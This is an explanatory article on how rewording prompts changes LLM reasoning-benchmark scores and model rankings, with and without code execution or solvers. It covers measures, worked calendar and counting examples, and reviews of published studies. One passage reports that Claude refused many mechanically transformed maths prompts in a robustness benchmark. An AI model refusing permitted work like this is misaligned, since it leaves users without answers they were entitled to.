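# How Prompt Wording Changes LLM Reasoning Scores, With and Without Code or Solvers, and What That Does to Model Comparisons

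## Prompt templates, reasoning pipelines and how scores are compared

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Researchers usually measure how well an LLM reasons by testing it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The model's accuracy is the percentage it answers correctly, and most claims that one model reasons better than another are based on comparing their accuracies.

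Testers put each test question inside a prompt, which is the whole text the model reads. A prompt usually includes an instruction and a clause about the form of the answer, and sometimes a solved example. Testers also choose how the model reaches its answer. It may reason in text, write a program for a computer to run, or translate the question into a formal language for a solver, which is software that finds values satisfying stated conditions. Any of these choices can change a score, and a choice that changes two models' scores by different amounts can change which model scores higher.

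Handing the computation to a program might make scores, and comparisons between models, less dependent on wording. A Python interpreter returns the same output for the same program, however the original question was phrased. But the model still reads the question before it writes the program, so the wording may still affect the program and the score.

### An item and its template

An *item* is one test question with a known correct answer. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) generated 1,000 calendar-scheduling items by filling people's working days with random meetings and then adding constraints meant to leave a single solution. In one item, Emily, Melissa and Frank need half an hour together on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Emily has half-hour meetings at 10:00 and 16:00 and hour-long ones at 11:30 and 14:00. Melissa has half-hour meetings at 9:30 and 14:30. Frank has half-hour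 meetings at 10:00, 11:00, 12:30 and 16:30 and hour-long ones at 13:30 and 15:00, and does not want to meet after 9:30. The answer is 9:00 to 9:30. Without Frank's preference, 10:30 and 13:00 would also suit everyone.

A *prompt template* is the fixed text into which testers insert each item. Zheng and colleagues begin theirs by casting the model as an expert, then give five solved tasks, the new task and a cue for the solution. For the same kind of item, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, tell the model to identify the variables and constraints and write a Python program instead of solving the problem in prose. The program may use only Python's standard library, and the output must be a list of three strings (day, start, end) with times on the 24-hour clock. Their template includes a sample of the output format but no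 solved task.

Researchers divide prompt templates into parts in different ways. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) divides them into task instruction, task detail, output format, examples and query. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), which studies templates in working applications, identifies seven types of component. Over 90% of the directives in its collection are commands, and the rest are questions. Five places in a template matter for reasoning tests.

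The first is the problem description. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) turns "Amy is in front of Bob" into "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the order of the statements. Neither change affects who stands in front of whom. A tester could reword the calendar item in the same way by listing the hours when Emily is free.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, wrote five wordings of the instruction for each subject area. Some put the question before the material it concerns and others put it after. Some begin with a command to read, while others present the material without one.

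The answer-format clause appears next to the instruction. In the same set, "Answer with the letter of the correct option only" and "Reply with a single letter" mean the same thing to a human reader, but a model may treat "only" as a ban on writing anything else, including its working.

An *exemplar* is a worked example placed in the prompt. It sets the form of the answer and can also set the style of the work. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) copy each sentence of a sample problem into a comment and put its translation into code directly underneath, so that the model will translate the next problem sentence by sentence.

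The last place is the tool description, which exists only when the model is allowed to call outside programs. It lists those programs, what each returns and the syntax for calling them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put it before the ordinary template, which they leave unchanged.

A *wording* is one version of a template that keeps the task's meaning unchanged. Testers often generate wordings automatically. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) had an LLM paraphrase existing prompts into twelve templates, which differ in how they phrase the instruction, whether they label options with letters or numbers, and how they ask for the answer.

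It is hard to guarantee that two prompts mean the same thing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, assumes that its paraphrased prompts do. Where they don't, it wrongly counts a change of task as sensitivity to wording. The same problem could arise in the item about Frank and Melissa. "Frank has to leave by 9:30" and "Frank will not start a meeting after 9:30" look like paraphrases, but the second permits a meeting from 9:30 to 10:00. Melissa is busy then, so both versions have the same answer. If her schedule were different, the answers could differ, and a model that answered both versions correctly would look unstable. Templates with the same meaning can also differ in layout. In *JudgeSense*, the query starts 46% of the way through one template and 9% of the way through another.

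### Five routes from item to answer

A *pipeline* is the route from task description to scored answer. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits this route into two stages. A trace generator turns the item into intermediate text, either reasoning or a program. An executor then produces the answer from the item and that text. The calendar item shows how the pipelines differ in these two stages.

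In *plain-language reasoning*, the model works the problem out in text and states the answer without using an outside program. It might write that Frank's preference leaves only 9:00 to 9:30, that Emily's first meeting starts at 10:00 and Melissa's at 9:30, and so the slot suits all three. The model does both stages. For this route, Tong and colleagues tell the model in the prompt not to use code, because some models would otherwise do so.

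In *code simulation* the model writes a program and then works out in text what the program would output. With times in minutes after midnight, so that 9:00 is 540, a program for the item could be:

```python
busy = [(600,630), (690,750), (840,900), (960,990),    # Emily
        (570,600), (870,900),                          # Melissa
        (600,630), (660,690), (750,780), (810,870),
        (900,960), (990,1020)]                         # Frank
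for s in range(540, 991):
    if s + 30 <= 570 and all(s + 30 <= b or s >= e for b, e in busy):
        print(s)
        break
```

The model then traces the loop without running the code. At s = 540 the meeting ends at 570, no busy period has begun, and the program would print 540. This route is useful for comparison, though it seems pointless as a way of getting answers. It uses a program, as code execution does, but the model does the computing, as in plain-language reasoning.

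In *code execution*, a computer runs the program. Tong and colleagues run the same program that the model wrote for the simulation route, so any gap between the two routes comes from whether the model or the computer carried it out. An interpreter does not make arithmetic mistakes, but it also does not correct a program in which the model typed 680 for 11:30 instead of 690, or misread Frank's preference. The label describes only the final step, so it also covers cases where the model solves the whole item in text and then writes a program that prints 9:00, and the computer does none of the solving.

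In a *solver pipeline*, the model translates the problem into a formal language, a step called *formalization*, and a solver finds the answer. An item like this one is usually translated into a constraint satisfaction problem, which He and Wang, following the standard textbook, define by a set of variables, a set of possible values for each, and a set of constraints on the combinations. Here the only variable is the start time s, with values from 540 to 990. Each of the twelve busy periods, from b to e, adds the constraint that s + 30 ≤ b or s ≥ e, and Frank's preference adds s + 30 ≤ 570. Z3, a widely used solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, can take these constraints and return s = 540.

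That version is *declarative* because it states what counts as a solution but not how to find one. The Python loop above is *imperative* because the model designed the search. The same mistake can affect the two differently. If the model omits Frank's preference, the loop still prints 9:00 because it tries times in order from 9:00, and the item counts as correct although the program is wrong. Z3 now has three admissible times and may return any of them.

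Solver pipelines and code execution can look alike because testers often have models write Z3 constraints inside a Python file. They differ in whether the model or the solver designs the search. Other problems call for other solvers, and the survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers logic programming, theorem provers and planners. Planners take problems in PDDL, a language for describing actions, starting states and goals. Many solver pipelines also include a repair step. For example, He and Wang send syntax errors back to the model and let it retry up to ten times.

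In a *tool loop*, the model decides at each step whether to call a program or to answer. For example, if a tool returns the times when all the named people are free, the model could call it, receive 9:00, 10:30 and 13:00, apply Frank's preference and answer 9:00. It could also skip the call and reason in text. In the loop that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built, the model writes a call on its own line and the software appends the tool's output on the next line. The episode ends when the model writes an answer line, has made six calls or runs out of its allotted length. *Call frequency* is the share of items on which the model calls a tool at least once. It doesn't apply to the other four pipelines, because there the tester decides whether a program runs.

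Every pipeline ends with a *readout*, the rule that turns the model's output into an answer that can be marked right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues extract the time with a pattern-matching expression and require an exact match with the reference answer. Amonkar and colleagues accept any time that violates none of the item's constraints. The two rules can score the same answer differently. In another item that Zheng and colleagues print, Harold is free all day, Patrick has six half-hours open, and the prompt does not ask for the earliest. The reference answer is 9:30, so a model that proposed 12:00 would fail the exact match but pass the constraint check.

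### Measures

The simplest way to describe how much a model depends on wording is to score it under several wordings and measure the spread. The *accuracy range* is the highest score minus the lowest. The *standard deviation* across wordings, which Hua and colleagues use, takes every score into account, so one odd template affects it less. Adding wordings can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with five and twelve templates are hard to compare.

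Both figures can miss instability on individual items, because a model may lose some items under a new wording and gain as many others, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Jiang and Zhai therefore sort the items into three groups: correct under both of two wordings, wrong under both, and correct under exactly one. The share correct under both is *paired consistency*. Mean accuracy equals paired consistency plus half the share correct under exactly one. A model that scores 70% and 62% under two wordings has a mean of 66%, but its paired consistency could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. At 62%, the change in wording affects whether the model is correct on 8% of the items, and at 32%, it does so on 68%.

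Agreement between wordings is limited as a measure of quality, since a model can give the same wrong answer to both. On yes/no questions, a bias toward one answer also raises agreement. If a model answers "yes" nine times in ten regardless of the question, two independent answers will match on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). Jiang and Zhai report a version of agreement that discounts matches of this kind.

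Comparisons between models need measures of their own. *Rank correlation* between wordings captures whether the order of the models survives. Hua and colleagues rank K models under each of two templates, take the difference d in each model's rank, and compute Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then average ρ over all pairs of templates. Kendall's tau, which *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies to rankings before and after paraphrasing, does a similar job by counting pairs of models: pairs in the same order minus pairs in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. Neither coefficient registers the size of a gap. Two models a tenth of a point apart that swap places lower ρ exactly as much as two neighbours ten points apart.

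The *wording spread* of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski keeps the sizes. For models A and B, let D(w) be A's accuracy minus B's under wording w. Then

S = max D(w) − min D(w),

with the maximum and minimum taken over the wordings. A wording that makes the benchmark five points harder for both models leaves D alone and adds nothing to S. Only the *model–template interaction*, the part of a template's effect that differs from one model to another, can widen the spread. It follows too that S can never exceed the sum of the two models' accuracy ranges, and it reaches that ceiling when A's best wording is B's worst and the other way round.

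A *ranking reversal* occurs when model A leads model B under one wording and trails it under another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski require a lead of more than five points in each direction to avoid counting reversals between models that are practically tied. A pair can have a large spread without a reversal if one model stays ahead under every wording.

Finally, *pipeline advantage* is a model's accuracy with code or a solver minus its accuracy in plain-language reasoning, on the same items. Prompting for a program requires a different template from prompting for an explanation, so every pipeline advantage also includes the effect of changing the instructions. Tong and colleagues keep that change small by adding an instruction to write and simulate code to an otherwise closely matched prompt. Any effect of wording on the plain-language score also affects the pipeline advantage.

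### An invented comparison

The numbers below are invented. Two models, A and B, answer the same items under three wordings, first in plain language and then with code execution. There are so many items that chance does not affect the scores.

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain language | 70 | 62 | 66 | 8 |
| B, plain language | 64 | 68 | 65 | 4 |
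| A minus B, plain language | +6 | −6 | +1 | **12** |
| A, code execution | 85 | 84 | 85 | 1 |
| B, code execution | 80 | 81 | 79 | 2 |
| A minus B, code execution | +5 | +3 | +6 | **3** |
| A's pipeline advantage | 15 | 22 | 19 | 7 |
| B's pipeline advantage | 16 | 13 | 14 | 3 |

In plain language, the wording spread is 12 points. A tester who used the first wording would report a six-point lead for A, and one who used the second would report a six-point lead for B. Both leads exceed the five-point threshold, so this is also a reversal under the strict rule. Averaged over the three wordings, the models are nearly level, at 66.0 and 65.7. Switching from the first wording to the second lowers A's score by eight points and raises B's by four. The average change is a two-point loss, and the interaction is the remaining six-point drop for A and six-point gain for B.

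With code execution, the spread falls to 3 points and A leads under every wording. The mean rank correlation shows the same change more crudely, because with only two models ρ for any pair of wordings is either 1 or −1. With plain-language reasoning, the second wording gives the opposite ranking from the other two, so the mean is −1/3. With code, all three rankings agree and the mean is 1.

Which model gains more from code depends on the wording. Under the first wording, B gains 16 points and A gains 15. Under the second, A gains 22 and B gains 13. Almost all of this change comes from the plain-language baselines, because the second wording raises B's score and lowers A's when they reason in text, while the code scores barely move. A study with one template could therefore measure both models' code scores almost perfectly and still misjudge the benefit of code, in a direction that depends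 on the template.

The invented code scores were chosen to be steady, but real ones may not be. Suppose the second wording led B to misread a constraint and write faulty programs, so that its score with code under that wording fell from 81 to 66. The interpreter would run those programs correctly, but that would not fix the misreading. A's lead with code would then be 5, 18 and 6 points across the three wordings, a spread of 13 points, which is one point wider than in plain language.

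## Plain-language reasoning: how rewording a task changes the answer

Research on prompt wording began with models that answer directly, without code or solvers. Its best-known results are from 2023 and 2024 and cover older, mostly small models on tasks that usually call for a short answer without showing any steps.

### Early results

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of the prompt. Their software rewrites a template by rule. It can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:", use a different separator after it, or label a list of options with letters or Roman numerals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts, put one or five examples in the prompt, and tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5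 points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B. A wider search over 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 gave a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

The 76 comes from Sclar and colleagues' main results, for which the models wrote nothing. The researchers computed the probability that the model gave to each permitted answer and marked the item correct if the right answer had the highest probability. A model that works through the problem first might recover from a layout that makes its first guess wrong, but the models in this test could not do that.

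Prompt layout also changed how the models ranked. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so random selection of items is a poor explanation for most of them.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions themselves. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them, leaving about 240 per task for a set of simple language tasks and 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The main study tested 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. For 15 of 25 tasks, at least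 one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

On one BIG-bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth of eleven under another. This is a worst case, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the pair of paraphrases with the lowest rank agreement out of some 15,000 possible pairs. Each score also rests on only 100 items, which leaves a margin of about ten points either way at 50% accuracy. Their average figures show less disagreement. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every template ranks the models identically and near 0 when the rankings have nothing in common, ran from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple language tasks and from 0.74 to 0.82 on the three logical-deduction tasks. So the models' order was steadier on the tasks closest to reasoning, though the logical-deduction templates also included an example of the answer format, which may account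 for part of the difference. For BIG-bench, Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, and Hua and colleagues attribute part of the apparent sensitivity in studies like these to rigid scoring.

### From a changed word to a changed answer

An LLM writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks the most probable token at temperature 0, or makes a weighted random draw at higher temperatures. It adds the chosen token to the text, and every later step depends on that token.

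Suppose, using invented numbers, that under one wording of the calendar item the model gives probability 0.42 to starting its working with "Frank" and 0.40 to "Emily", and that under another wording the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.43. At temperature 0, this small shift changes the first word from "Frank" to "Emily". A model that starts with Frank reaches his preference immediately and has only 9:00 to 9:30 left to check. One that starts with Emily lists her free hours, then Melissa's, and may choose 10:30 before it gets to Frank's preference. Most such differences in the first word don't affect the final answer, but a few do.

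The clearest evidence that small early differences between responses can grow comes from agent tasks run repeatedly with the same prompt. In the 2026 study *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Qwen3-32B's runs on one set-up diverged at a median of the ninth token at temperature 0.6, and at the 32nd even at temperature 0. In one case, a difference at token 94 led to a different strategy and the opposite outcome. If runs with identical prompts can diverge this early, runs with reworded prompts have at least as many chances to. So different outcomes under two wordings don't prove that the wording was the cause.

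*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) looked for the point inside a model where it begins to process two wordings of a problem differently. The researchers took 677 grade-school maths problems and either swapped the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, so that "$5" became "5 dollars". Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each version at temperature 0. Qwen2.5-7B got 28.8% of the problems right in the original and wrong in the variant, compared with 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 45.1% for Mistral-7B. Rewriting numbers hurt all three models more than swapping names. These rates count only losses, so they overstate the drop in accuracy by the share of problems that went from wrong to right.

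Han and colleagues compared the two versions by reading off a provisional prediction at each layer and measuring the gap between the predictions. The gap stayed small on problems where the answer stayed the same and kept widening on problems where it flipped. In Mistral, the gap on flipped problems was 1.7 times as large as on stable ones at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. The gap predicts flips only modestly. A score based on how often it widens from one layer to the next reached an AUC of 0.679 at best, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they measured at the answer token, they would miss a divergence partway through the reasoning.

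### A bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same idea into mathematics by treating the model as a function. Cut the network at some layer. The vector h holds what the model has computed so far at the end of the prompt, and the remaining layers turn h into a probability π(y | h) for each possible next token y. Two wordings give two vectors, h₀ and h₁, which differ by Δh = h₁ − h₀. The first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function by its tangent, and gives

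log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh,

where g is the gradient at h₀: how fast the log-probability changes as each component of h changes. The dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so, to the same approximation,

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖.

If the right-hand side were near zero, the model would have to give the token almost the same probability under both wordings.

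Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models with at most about 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 items from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama3.2-3B, ‖g‖ shrinks in the later layers, but ‖Δh‖, the distance between the vectors for equivalent prompts, grows from near zero to about 70, and the product rises. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly did the opposite, moving pictures of the same class closer together through its first three stages. They conclude that LLMs spread equivalent prompts apart, whereas a classifier would cluster them. The comparison is loose because they scaled the image vectors to length 1, which caps any distance at 2, while a distance of 70 means the language-model vectors were not scaled this way. If those vectors get longer with depth, the distance between them grows even when the angle stays the same.

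They also copied the vector from one wording into the model's run on the other at a chosen layer, then let the remaining layers proceed. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they copied a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. A gap of 2.49 is a factor of about 12 in probability, and 0.73 is a factor of about 2. Some of that drop is expected in any case, because copying later leaves fewer layers in which the rest of the prompt can push the two runs apart again.

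Liu and Chu fitted a regression that uses the prompt template and the question to predict the next token's *logit*, the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. In nine of the eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the logit than the question did.

That is a smaller problem than it looks, at least for accuracy. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes an option letter the natural next token. Others stop right after the last option, where a model could just as easily begin a sentence. Such a change can raise or lower the scores of all the letters together, but the model's choice depends only on which letter scores highest. Consistent with this, Liu and Chu found that the log-probability of a randomly chosen wrong option moved about as much between wordings as that of the right one.

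The bound also doesn't explain why a particular answer changes, because it only limits how large the change can be. If Δh is at right angles to g, the tangent approximation predicts no change at all, however large the product of their lengths. The bound is the same whether a rewording corrects an answer or makes it wrong. The approximation is safe only when Δh is small, and the measured distances are not obviously small. The analysis also covers only one token, whereas a model that reasons in text picks hundreds. Liu and Chu name the linear approximation and the single token as limitations. Their analysis is a fair account of why equivalent prompts need not get identical probabilities, but whether that difference leads to a wrong answer still depends on the kind of fork described above.

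### The same counting problem written twice

To see how many answers change with wording, a tester needs two versions of each problem that certainly mean the same thing. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) comes close by starting from a formal specification of each problem. The specification lists a set of entities, the objects to build from them (a selection, a sequence or a division into groups) and constraints on those objects. In one example, the task is to count the ways to choose five of seven books and line them up. Two of the seven are on maths and one is on physics. All three must be included, with the maths books side by side and both to the left of the physics book, which gives 144 ways. A solver computes the exact count from the specification, and fixed sentence patterns turn the specification into English.

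The problems are written in stiff English. One is to count the ways to obtain an object called choose₀ by selecting seven of ten labelled elements "without replacement". To test the effect of wording, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite such problems as small stories. In the story for this problem, a debate coach picks seven of ten students. The rewrites had to keep every quantity, unlike those in the benchmark GSM-Symbolic, which also changes the numbers. Gemini then translated each story back into the formal language, and the solver computed the answer again. Zhou and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if the two answers matched. This gave 661 pairs of original and rewritten problems, from which they drew 300 at random.

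The check is strict, but it would miss a rewording that changes the problem and keeps the same count. For example, choosing three students to leave at home gives 120, the same as choosing seven to take. The pairs also favour problems that Gemini, one of the four models tested, could translate in both directions.

Each model ran at temperature 0 with instructions to reason step by step and put the final number in a box. The first three numeric columns below are Zhou and colleagues' scores, and the last two are calculated from them.

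| Model | Template, % | Rewrite, % | Both correct, % | Exactly one correct, % | Exactly one, if the outcomes were unrelated, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.42 | 79.56 | 72.51 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| gpt-5.1 | 82.25 | 80.25 | 74.23 | 14.0 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.38 | 89.28 | 84.33 | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| gpt-5.5 | 92.59 | 94.55 | 91.83 | 3.5 | 12.1 |

For gpt-5.1, accuracy falls by only 2 points from the template to the rewrite, but about 14% of items, or 42 of the 300, change outcome. The paired column shows that 74.23% of items are correct under both wordings. Since 82.25% are correct under the template, 8.02% are correct under the template alone, and the same subtraction gives 6.02% correct under the rewrite alone. Most of these changes cancel in the average. For gpt-5.5, the corresponding shares are 0.76% and 2.72%, so about 3.5% of items, or ten, change outcome.

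Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that gets 93% right has few wrong answers that could differ between versions. To allow for this, the last column gives the share of items that would change outcome if success on one version were independent of success on the other. The actual share is 46% of that level for gpt-5.1 and 29% for gpt-5.5, so gpt-5.5 is more consistent even after allowing for its accuracy. Only ten items changed outcome for gpt-5.5, but with 300 pairs the sampling margins for the share that changed don't overlap, at roughly 10% to 18% for gpt-5.1 and 1% to 6% for gpt-5.5.

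The four models rank in the same order under both wordings, but the gaps between them change. Gemini's lead over gpt-5.1 grows from 5.1 points on the templates to 9.0 on the rewrites. Each score has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, so this 3.9-point increase could be chance.

Zhou and colleagues compare the template with the rewrite but don't report how often outcomes change when the template is run twice, so the 14% mixes the effect of wording with whatever would change on a plain rerun. Temperature 0 reduces rerun variation but doesn't eliminate it, as the agent runs above show. The missing control would be inexpensive to add. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running an evaluation ten or more times on fixed inputs, then checking whether a change exceeds the variation between those runs. Until someone does this for the 300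 pairs, 14% is best read as an upper limit on how often this rewording changed gpt-5.1's outcomes.

CombEval also compares plain-language reasoning with a setting in which the prompt asks only for Python code, but it does so on a separate suite of 1,500 problems. The rewrite test gives one set of scores per model and no separate Python scores, so it doesn't show whether the same 14% would shrink if a computer did the counting.

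The error analysis by Zhou and colleagues suggests that running a program would not fix some of these errors, because it doesn't correct a misread condition. In 208 wrong answers by gpt-5.5, they found that the model sometimes took "not all together" to mean that no two members of the group are adjacent. If five people stand in a line and three of them are friends, there are 84 orders in which the friends are not all together, but only 12 in which no two of them are adjacent.

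### Newer models

Whether sensitivity shrinks as models improve depends on what the tester changes and on whether the model reasons before it answers.

Scores varied least with wording in Ku (2026), *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, which tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three instructions. One was a simple request for the answer, one cast the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one required the answer letter and nothing else. In that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, an equivalence test showed that every difference was within two points. Requiring only a letter has little effect on these models because they reason in a separate phase before answering, and their scores are also too close to 100% to rise much.

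Wording made much less difference to one of Ku's small models on the larger of two tests. On a separate test of 77 questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the three instructions, a range of 17 points. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, a range of 1.5 points, though its accuracy was too variable for Ku to establish that the instructions were equivalent.

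*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring figures. It changed the questions themselves on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using three kinds of paraphrase written by GPT-4o, and asked for an answer letter. The worst of the three lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66, while none of the six open models lost more than 1.2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which is the most likely reason it looks so much less stable here than in Ku's test, though the questions and the kind of change also differ. Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases by an LLM may also be easier than what people write, because they standardise the language.

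Typos and spacing errors lowered every model's score. The worst of these changes reduced scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and 7.1 to 9.4 for the open models, so scale gave little protection against them. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in text also helped little, cutting its average loss on the three most damaging kinds of word-level change from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Heavier distortion widens the gaps between models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Jeffrey (2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations to the text of competition mathematics problems. Most frontier models held up, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was the exception among the frontier models because it refused many of the transformed prompts. A refusal is scored as a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

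Among open models, size and family don't reliably predict how sensitive a model is to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares 50 open models under five templates that differ in details such as letter case and separators, and measures how much each model's internal use of the input shifts. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted least and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model shifted most, but no family was the most stable throughout.

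Model rankings can change for reasons other than equivalent rewording. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that seven open models ranked differently when given a direct question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the same request with examples. Those prompts ask for different kinds of work, and some apparent failures occurred because the software could not extract a final answer from the output. For equivalent rewordings, the best evidence of improvement is the fall from 14% to 3.5% between gpt-5.1 and gpt-5.5, though it covers only one kind of problem, with one rewrite per item.

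## Code pipelines: separating the writing of a program from running it

When a tester asks a model for a program and runs it, the model writes its reasoning in Python instead of English, and a Python interpreter, rather than the model, carries out the steps. Either change could explain a higher score, and the difference matters for prompt wording. Writing Python might help by forcing the model to specify what a loosely worded question asks. But if all the benefit comes from the interpreter, running the code only prevents mistakes made after the model has read the question.

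### One program, carried out twice

Tong and colleagues separate the two changes by adding code simulation between plain-language reasoning and code execution. Moving from plain language to simulation changes only the form of the reasoning, and moving from simulation to execution changes only what carries out the computation.

Tong and colleagues took 40 tasks from two existing collections, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and from a set of their own. The tasks include arithmetic with long numbers, sorting, string matching, shortest paths and hard optimization problems such as the travelling salesman. Six models answered 1,113 problems three times each with different random seeds, for 20,034 attempts per route. Accuracy was 17.21% in plain language, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. The gap was 0.15 percentage points between simulation and plain language (95% interval −0.30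 to +0.61) and 31.47 points between execution and simulation (29.20 to 33.71). Tong and colleagues conclude that code helps on these tasks mainly because it can be executed reliably.

The narrow interval on the small gap rules out an average benefit of more than about two-thirds of a point from writing the working as code. The reason the benefit is so small is less clear. In the simulation route, the model writes the program, the reasoning about it and the answer in one response, and nothing makes it follow the program line by line. A model that ignored its program and solved the item in its usual way would score about what it scores in plain language. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes answer straight from the question. A quarter of the tasks also come from groups where every route scored 0%, which leaves little room for a difference.

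### Where the 31 points come from

Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when the computer runs it. Code execution is wrong exactly when C fails, so its error rate is Pr(not C). Simulation can be wrong with a good program or with a bad one. With a good program, the model may work out the output incorrectly, and e is the rate at which it does so. With a bad program, the model may still state the right answer, and r is the rate at which it does that. So the simulation error is Pr(C)·e + Pr(not C)·(1 − r), and subtracting the execution error gives

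simulation error − execution error = Pr(C)·e − Pr(not C)·r.

Pr(C)·e is the share of attempts that the interpreter saves, and Pr(not C)·r is the share that the model rescues from its own faulty program. Tong and colleagues measured 33.08% and 1.61%, and the difference is 31.47 points, the same as the gap in accuracy. The equation is bookkeeping and would hold for any set of results, so the match confirms only that the counts are consistent. Together with the overall accuracies, the two figures also give the full breakdown of attempts:

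| Share of attempts, % | Simulated answer right | Simulated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Executed answer right | 15.76 | 33.08 |
| Executed answer wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 |

The models wrote a working program in 48.84% of attempts. In 33.08% of all attempts they wrote one but stated its output wrongly, so e = 33.08/48.84 = 68%. The rescue rate r is 1.61 out of the 51.16% of attempts without a working program, or 3%. This is an upper limit on real rescues, because the model may never have looked at the program.

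Wording matters most in the bottom row of the table. The program itself failed on about half of all attempts, and an interpreter cannot help with those. Among the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% ran but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% contained a syntax error and 9% ran out of time. An answer may be marked wrong because the program rests on a misread question or a bad method, or because a correct result is in a form that the marking rule doesn't accept. Changing the prompt could affect any of these.

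### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The difference between knowing a procedure and carrying it out was also central to a public argument in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models had to print every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each size.

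Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which take 31 moves. From eight disks (255 moves) onwards, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. This condition resembles giving a model a correct program and asking it to simulate the code.

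Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came from the length of the required answer. At about ten tokens a move, the list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But the models failed at around eight or nine disks, where the list takes 2,550 or 5,110 tokens. Lawsen concedes that these lists fit easily but argues that models cut long lists short anyway, citing an output that breaks off with a remark that the pattern continues. Some answers probably failed that way, but truncation doesn't explain the illegal moves and repeated positions that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports among the failures.

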